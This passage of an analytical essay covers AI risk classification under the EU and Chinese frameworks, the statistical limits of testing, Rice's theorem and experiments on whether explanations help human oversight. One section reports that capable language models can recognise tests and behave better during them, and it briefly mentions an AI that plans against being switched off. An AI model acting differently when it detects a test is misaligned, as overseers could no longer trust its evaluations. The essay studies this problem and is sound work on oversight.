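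European standards bodies have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists with a September 2026 edition. It is for organisations in any sector that sell AI systems or put them into service. Until the standards are approved, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, gives practical recommendations. AESIA plans to update the guideline as the standards develop.

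### China's framework

China's National Technical Committee 260, a cybersecurity standards body, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The framework grades risks instead of listing high-risk uses. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The 2024 version sorted risks by type without grading them.

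The Chinese criteria differ most clearly from the EU's classes in how they treat scale. Suppose a corner shop and a national bank both use the same agent to answer complaints and pay small refunds. The EU would put both uses in the same class, but the Chinese criteria could put the bank's use in a higher grade because a fault there would reach millions of customers. Before adding a use to the list in Annex III, the European Commission must still weigh how many people it could harm, how easily they could reverse the result and whether they could avoid relying on it. But these factors apply to a whole category of use, while under the Chinese framework they can apply to a single system.

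Controllability is one of the framework's general aims. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the official statement as calling for "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" development, and the 2024 version listed AI becoming uncontrollable among its ethical risks. The three grading criteria do not include explainability, so a readable credit model and an opaque one could receive the same grade if they were equally capable and widely used.

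The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the grades as a rubric for each sector's regulators to adapt. The same committee is working on a standard for classifying and grading AI applications, which may show how a regulator should combine the three criteria. For now, an opaque system of modest intelligence used by 50 million people could plausibly belong in several of the five grades.

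### When high stakes favour the opaque model

Mann advises accepting lower performance for the sake of explainability, but London objects that less accurate medical models lead to more deaths. Suppose 200 patients in a hospital develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in one year. Staff would get early warnings about 170 of them with an opaque model and 160 with a readable one, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model would therefore mean ten fewer early warnings.

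But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. If nurses act on 80 percent of the opaque model's correct alarms, 136 patients get early treatment. If seeing the reasons leads them to act on 90 percent of the readable model's correct alarms, 144 patients do. With the opaque model's rate at 80 percent, the readable model does better whenever its own rate is above 85 percent. So even someone who cares only about lives saved can't choose between the models on accuracy alone. The hospital would have to measure how often its staff act on each model's alarms.

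Transparency can also rise with the stakes without requiring a readable model. Publishing error rates for each group of patients, recording every alarm and testing each new version take work, but they don't make the model less accurate. Article 13 mostly requires information of this kind. The graded view is therefore much easier to defend for documentation, test results and logs than for readability, because requiring a readable model may sometimes lead to more deaths. The view is also compatible with Rudin's milder proposal, since the hospital could report how a readable model performed on the same patients.

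### Factors besides severity

The severity of a possible error is, on its own, a poor guide to what people need to know about a system. At least five other factors matter: whether people can undo the error, how long they have to intervene, whether they would notice it, whether anyone is owed reasons for the decision, and how widely the system is used. These factors affect both the kind and the amount of information people need. The table applies them to a spam filter, a hospital sepsis alert and an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

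| | Spam filter | Hospital alert | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious error | A job offer goes to junk | A patient dies of untreated sepsis | €40,000 goes to a fraudster |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, until the junk folder empties | Only if they catch it early | Rarely |
| Time to intervene | Days | Hours or less | Seconds, unless someone must approve |
| Do errors show? | Missed spam does, lost mail often doesn't | Missed cases do, false alarms sometimes don't | When the real supplier complains |
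| Who is owed reasons? | Hardly anyone | The patient, from her doctor | The company and its auditors |
| Breadth of use | One task, billions of messages | One task, many hospitals | Any task its tools allow |
| Most useful information | Error rates and a visible junk folder | Error rates by patient group, and the signs behind each alarm | Payment details before approval, and full logs |

The spam filter has the lowest stakes per error but may make the most errors. If it handles a billion messages a day and wrongly junks one in 10,000, people lose 100,000 real messages daily, and a few of those will matter a great deal. Explaining each decision would help little, since most people would never read the explanations. A junk folder lets them find lost mail without knowing how the filter works. Publishing the filter's rules would help spammers get around them, so some opacity is useful.

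The hospital alert is harder to judge from its results. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alarm and the patient never develops sepsis, the drugs may have worked or the alarm may have been false. Treatment hid the danger in the pneumonia records in the same way. Brief reasons could help, because a nurse who learns that a fast pulse and falling blood pressure set off the alarm can check both in a minute. The doctor can then give the patient reasons based on her own examination.

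For the payment agent, information about the action matters more than the model's reasoning. Suppose a fraudster sends a fake invoice in a real supplier's name with a new account number. If the agent has to ask for approval, the finance clerk needs to see that number beside the old one. A fluent paragraph about why the invoice is due could make her less careful. If the agent can pay without approval, any explanation will come too late to stop the payment, and the company has to rely on spending caps and a list of permitted accounts.

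These factors can also conflict. The lender could undo a wrong refusal within a day by granting the loan, so severity and reversibility suggest a fairly low grade. But the lender never learns which refusals were wrong, and the applicant is owed reasons, so she still has a strong claim to an explanation, which a single grade would hide. The graded view works better as a set of separate questions, where severity mainly determines how strong the evidence must be and the other factors determine what kind of information people need.

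### One model with thousands of uses

Classification by use also groups systems that work very differently. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant can fall into the same risk class although they differ in how they become biased, how well anyone can explain them and who answers for them. They propose five technical types for research on public administration: hand-coded, glass-box (readable), black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. A regulator could combine such types with classes of use. The Omnibus does this in a limited way by giving generative and agentic AI their own codes, but only to specify which kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to check.

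General-purpose models cause a deeper problem. The lender's network has one purpose, which the lender can write down, test and monitor, but a large language model may draft advertisements for one customer, summarise medical notes for another and write software for a third. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that, under the draft guidelines, providers of systems with several possible uses must describe those uses. A provider could describe ten uses but hardly thousands, and it can't describe uses that its customers haven't invented yet.

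The Act therefore also regulates the models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, give companies that build on the models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. None of these duties requires a developer to explain how a model reaches its outputs.

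These rules already apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the duties from August 2025 and their enforcement from August 2026. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* lists August 2027 as the deadline for developers of models released before August 2025. The amount of computation used in training is a rough measure of what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to the stakes of any one use, because a model above the threshold may be used to write birthday poems and a much smaller one to help a doctor choose a dose.

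The two sets of rules leave a gap when a system's use changes and nobody reclassifies it. Suppose the lender buys a language model to draft letters, and a loan officer starts pasting in bank statements and asking whether the customer can afford a loan. The system is now judging creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so the lender would have to document and test a model it did not build. The lender might not know the use had changed unless it checked the logs.

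Agents make this harder because they can choose intermediate tasks themselves. If the lender tells an agent to reduce late payments, the agent might estimate which customers can pay and chase those first. It would then be judging people's finances, even though nobody gave it that purpose. Enzai, which sells AI compliance software, reads the draft guidelines as treating a group of agents that work towards a high-risk decision as one high-risk system. That would stop companies from escaping the rules by dividing a task among agents, but someone would still have to notice that the agents are making such a decision.

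The lender could prevent much of this by narrowing what the agent can do. If the agent can read due dates but not income or spending, it has little basis for judging anyone's finances, and the lender can describe its purpose well enough to classify and test it. The narrower agent would also be less useful, since companies buy general-purpose systems largely for tasks they did not plan.

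## How much testing can prove without looking inside

People who trust tested performance and people who demand to know how a system works disagree partly about the statistical question of how low a failure rate tests can establish when nobody can see inside the system. A few thousand tests can show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but no feasible number of tests can show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

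### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how high p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would have made such a clean run less than 5 percent likely, so the highest value left satisfies

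(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, if a test finds no mistakes, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most 3 divided by the number of cases tested. If a lender's complaints agent answers 3,000 test letters without a serious mistake, the lender can therefore say with that confidence that the agent makes serious mistakes in at most 1 letter in 1,000. With a single mistake during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the lender would need about 4,700 letters to make the same claim. The bound is weaker for smaller groups. If 150 of the 3,000 letters came from recent immigrants, the agent could still be getting 2 percent of their letters wrong.

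Tests work well when the outcome they measure is this common. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, counted cancers that occur in several women per 1,000, so 106,000 participants were enough for a useful comparison.

Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that they do no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. The fleet could drive that in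 about two months.

A company with 5,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in three months. But it would be running a large fleet on public roads before it had the evidence that the fleet was safe.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets the hardest targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a widely quoted requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of each aircraft's critical systems. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate, which is about 342,000 years for one unit.

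Testing many copies of a system at once does not help enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and they can rarely afford to test more than ten.

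Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

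They also show how little a clean record proves by itself. If all an engineer knows about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t/(t + s)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. An engineer who needs a 50 percent chance of a million hours without failure, but has time to test for only 1,000, must have good reason before testing to expect the system to run that long.

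These arguments concern software that people wrote line by line, so they would apply even if engineers could read all of the code. Reading the code helps only if it provides evidence that testing cannot. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

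Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run ten a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months. The lender's network is somewhat similar, since a computer could score a million past or invented applicants in minutes. But someone also has to find out whether each answer was right, and a borrower may take a year or more to default. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

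### When the trials differ from real use

The rule of three depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail: the trials resemble real use, the system stays the same, testers notice every failure, and the system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of the NIH ones, so a program could have scored 0.861 using only the hospital each image came from. The researchers also trained a second network to identify the hospital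 from the image, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for both institutions.

The first test followed the usual practice of using patients the network had never seen, so the score of 0.931 would have looked trustworthy. Within each hospital, where knowing the image's source could not help, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The pneumonia network may also have ignored the cues that the second network used. To check, Zech and colleagues trained more networks on groups of patients, controlling how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from the two hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the network scored higher on images from those two hospitals but not on images from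 Indiana.

Other researchers made a similar mistake during the pandemic. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), most published papers on detecting COVID-19 took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such a test by telling adults apart from children.

People may also choose inputs to cause a failure. If the complaints agent wrongly pays out on one letter in a million, a fraudster who finds that letter can send it every day.

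### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests, and 0.47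 is slightly worse than guessing.

Epic and the Michigan researchers counted different things when they tested the company's sepsis model, so a larger sample would not have helped Epic. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting what the doctor already knew. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

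This first model was a weighted sum, which people can read, but it was proprietary. A doctor who saw only a list of its inputs could have asked about the antibiotics.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Although the second version is harder to read than the first, it performed better at all four.

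Even so, a good result at one hospital was a poor guide to the next. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. If the first had used 37, it would have missed more patients. False alarms were also common. Out of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan data, about 41 developed sepsis. The alarm caught about 25 of them and went off for about 163 patients who did not have it. These figures exclude the 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available.

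Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Changes, missed failures and recognised tests

The four health systems could not use their experience with Epic's first model as evidence about the second. In principle, the count of trials restarts at zero with every new version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix can introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence in it requires running the corrected program for a long time. When programmers change a few lines of ordinary software, they can sometimes argue that the rest works as before, but retraining a neural network may change every weight. If a vendor updates the complaints agent monthly, the lender has to repeat its 3,000-letter test every month or rely on a bound for a model it no longer uses.

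Missed failures weaken the bound in proportion. If reviewers notice only a share d of the mistakes, a clean run of n trials gives

p ≈ 3/(nd)

If reviewers who notice one serious mistake in four find none in 3,000 letters, the agent could still be making serious mistakes in as many as 1 letter in 250. The limit would be 1 in 1,000 if they noticed every mistake. A lender never finds out when its network refuses a good borrower, so even a million refusals wouldn't show how many were wrong.

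Even simple software can behave differently in tests than in real use. American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Language models can behave differently in tests without anyone deliberately programming them to. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers reported that some of the most capable models could often tell a test from real use, and that some behaved better when they recognised a test.

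Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials count as evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises to one in 100. If it recognises every test, more tests of the same kind add no such evidence. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as when those in Anthropic's misconfigured tests took the real internet for a simulation. Tests built from records of real tasks are harder to recognise, and testers can keep checking a model after release. But if they suspect that it recognises their tests, evidence from inside the model could be more useful than thousands of further trials.

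### Rice's theorem

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that proof, like testing, will not secure control of advanced AI. He believes people cannot fully explain, predict or control systems much more capable than themselves, and that the burden of proof is on those who disagree. He draws on mathematical results including Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

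Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how they are written. It covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "approved" at some point. Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the "approved" property. For any program A, she could write a second program that runs A without printing anything and then prints "approved" if A finishes. The second program prints the word only if A stops, so running the checker on it would tell her whether A stops. Turing showed that no program can do this for every A, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

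Rice's theorem rules out a universal safety checker, but not proofs about particular systems. The lender's network does the same 1.2 million multiplications for every applicant and then stops, so it always finishes. Researchers have proved rules for the collision-avoidance networks by treating them as fixed calculations. A checker can also answer "don't know" for some programs, and its users can then refuse to run them. With large networks, the usual obstacles are the time a proof takes and the difficulty of writing down the rule, which are serious but have little to do with Rice's theorem.

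The theorem also applies to programs whose code is public. Even if the imaginary checker reads every line, it will be wrong about some programs or never finish. So the theorem doesn't show that transparency is better than testing, but it is a reason to restrict the kinds of program that people have to check. A points table is about as restricted as a program can be.

Agents that write and run their own code are a harder case, because that code could be any program. A company can still reject code that its checker doesn't clear, stop every run after ten minutes and deny the code access to the payment system.

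Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because they would need to be as intelligent as the system to work it out. This seems right about individual decisions. A beginner cannot predict a chess program's moves, but she can predict that she will lose, and she can switch off the computer. Neither Rice's theorem nor the chess example shows whether she could still do so if the program planned for it. Laws and safety standards, though, mostly require a low enough failure rate under stated conditions, which is a weaker requirement than complete control.

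### Evidence that reduces the testing

The engineer who has time for only 1,000 hours of tests needs other grounds for confidence. A developer's good record is one, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has worked in all eight projects that used it, and she knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an expected chance of success in the ninth of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 percent, which is far too low for an aircraft.

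Testing can prove more when engineers know the mechanism, because one test can then cover many cases. Engineers who have seen a bridge hold 80 tonnes can trust it with 40, since they know that a lighter load strains it less. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually lacks this kind of continuity, and fails on odd combinations of events rather than under heavy loads. Developers can sometimes build some continuity in. Suppose the lender's engineers constrain the network so that another missed payment can never lower the estimated risk. Even without understanding the rest of the network, they then know that if it refuses an applicant with two missed payments, it would also refuse anyone who differs from her only in having missed more.

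With an enforced limit, engineers have to prove less about the opaque part by testing. Suppose the delivery drone may cross the airfield boundary at most once in a million flights. Testing the whole drone would take 3 million flights without a crossing. With a monitor, engineers could use 3,000 flights to show that the network sets a course across the boundary at most once in 1,000 flights, and 3,000 staged approaches to show that the monitor fails at most once in 1,000 approaches. If the two fail independently, these 6,000 tests support a crossing rate of about one in a million.

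Independence is hard to establish. Littlewood and Strigini note that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. The drone's network and monitor could also tend to fail on the same flights. Suppose 1 flight in 100 has a poor satellite signal, and each system fails on 10 percent of those flights and on no others. Each then fails on 1 flight in 1,000, but they fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as the engineers calculated. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can confirm independence at the levels aviation requires.

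A third option is to release a system gradually and watch it closely. Kalra and Paddock call for regulations that can change as driverless cars develop, because they expect uncertainty about the cars' safety to persist. The rule of three can help set the pace of expansion. After n uses without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably at most 3/n, so the next n uses should produce no more than about three serious failures. The lender could start its complaints agent on 100 letters and double the total each time no serious mistake had appeared. Each doubling would then risk about three serious mistakes at most, however many letters it added.

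A lender can tolerate three bad letters to get that evidence, since it can apologise and correct them. An aircraft maker needs strong evidence from other sources before the first passenger boards, because three airliner crashes would be unacceptable.

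## Whether explanations help people oversee AI

Testing and gradual release don't remove every error from a system, and many rules rely on a person to catch the rest. These rules are usually based on the assumption that a reviewer who sees the reasons for an output will notice when it is wrong. Most experiments so far have contradicted it. Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make results worse by also overruling correct outputs.

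### When review reduces errors

Suppose the lender's complaints agent drafts 1,000 replies and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every draft and corrects half of the wrong ones. She also introduces errors into 5 percent of the 900 good drafts, which adds 45 wrong replies. The lender sends out 50 + 45 = 95 wrong replies, so her review has cut the error rate from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

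e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means that

c/w > (1 − e)/e

With a 10 percent error rate, the right-hand side is 9. The reviewer's ratio is 50/5, or 10, which is just high enough. A more accurate agent needs a more selective reviewer. If the vendor cuts the agent's error rate to 1 percent, the ratio has to exceed 99. The same reviewer would then leave 5 errors in every 1,000 replies and add about 50, for a final error rate of about 5.5 percent.

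The formula weights all mistakes equally. If a missed error costs the lender ten times as much as a wrong override, the required ratio falls from 99 to 9.9, and the reviewer is again narrowly worth having.

An explanation helps if it raises c, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches, or lowers w, the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. But it may make her more likely to accept whatever she sees, which lowers both. Suppose explanations reduce c from 50 to 40 percent and w from 5 to 3 percent. When the agent errs in 10 percent of cases, the final error rate falls from 9.5 to 8.7 percent. When it errs in 30 percent, the final error rate rises from 18.5 to 20.1 percent. An explanation could therefore reduce errors in a trial of an accurate system but increase them if the system later becomes less accurate, which is when the lender most needs the reviewer.

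### Seeing the model's weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, which is a weighted sum of facts about each apartment. Everybody in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some of them saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

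The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms as a trap. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the United States, had the same result. People who saw a model with only two weights were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely.

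The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, and seeing the weights no longer hurt their performance. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but the difference nearly disappeared when the warning was shown.

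The warning showed people which cases to check more closely but did not explain the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to find such cases. The lender could use one to flag a 24-year-old who has already paid off a mortgage, although this model would make mistakes too.

Supporters of readable models can fairly reply that the researchers designed the trap by reading the weights. Someone who studies a model for days, as the doctors did with the pneumonia rules, may learn much that someone glancing at it beside each case would miss. The participants were also members of the public, and a professional valuer would probably have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning.

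### Explanations of wrong advice

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in those studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with the AI's help 75 percent. In such a task, anything that makes people defer to the AI more will raise their accuracy.

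Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. It got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions right. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or by a person for the reviews, and a short written argument for the logic questions.

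People working alone were right 82 percent of the time on the beer reviews. They were right 89 percent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations produced no significant improvement on any of the three tasks. They tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5 percent on book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

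For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A person who reads a decent argument for option B has less reason to work through option D. The researchers also tried giving arguments for the AI's top two answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because someone who distrusts an answer still has to find the right one.

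For images, saliency maps (also called heat maps) have done little better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The same review describes a comparison of three kinds of explanation in which 118 non-experts rated one kind well above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings are weak evidence about oversight, since people can also be satisfied with a good explanation of a wrong answer.

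### Clinicians with biased models

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues published a more direct test in 2023, using systematically biased models. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states took part. They read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether each patient with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary image model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

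Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had tried to make the models' faults obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions, and was surprised when they did not.

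A real model would more likely be sound for most patients and biased for some. Based on the averages in the table, clinicians would be better off without AI once the model was biased for about 20 percent of their patients if they saw no explanations, or about 33 percent if they did. These are rough estimates, and the study was an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average. In a hospital, doctors could examine the patient, which might make them rely less on the model, but they would also have less time.

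### Experts and automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on specialists in reading X-rays, which the Michigan clinicians were not. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 percent and 20 percent.

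The most experienced radiologists caught 45.5 percent of the errors and wrongly rejected 17.7 percent of the correct suggestions, a ratio of about 2.6. By the formula, they would improve on a system only if it was wrong in more than 28 percent of cases. For the least experienced, the threshold is about 50 percent. A mammography system good enough to buy should be wrong far less often than that. The experiment was designed to build radiologists' trust before giving them wrong suggestions, so they may do better with a real product whose weaknesses they know.

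Inexperience also mattered in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, in which people who read X-rays saw both a heat map and the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct advice but lost 9.6 points when the advice was wrong.

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, have a similar problem. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, cite an experiment in which trained pathologists working under time pressure abandoned their own correct assessments for wrong ones from an AI. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that AI assistance can lead to errors that matter for patients, and that young pathologists are the most vulnerable.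 It recommends showing them how confident the system is, which is roughly what worked for Bansal and colleagues. The evidence is still thin. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, on software for prostate biopsies, calls the risk "incompletely characterised".

Ibrahim and Hudson think opacity makes automation bias worse, because clinicians can't question a recommendation whose basis they can't see. That is plausible, but Jabbour's clinicians could see part of the basis for the advice and still followed it. Ibrahim and Hudson themselves warn that the explanation methods LIME and SHAP can give clinicians a false sense of security.

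Explanations also cannot help when the AI fails to raise an alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. If a sepsis alert system misses a patient, the nurse has no explanation to examine and must notice the fast pulse herself.

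### Results across 106 experiments

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task, so combining them is useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

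People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but adding a person made results worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, where the AI was better.

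Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which an AI was 73 percent accurate on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. That was 4 points below the AI alone, so they wrongly overrode the AI more often than they corrected it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

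This weakens a common justification for oversight. Organisations usually buy a system because it does a job better than their staff, and the review found the worst results in those cases. However, results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble work in a bank or a hospital. The review's average also measures only accuracy, and a court or a lender may accept a slightly higher error rate in return for having a person who can hear an objection.

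### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

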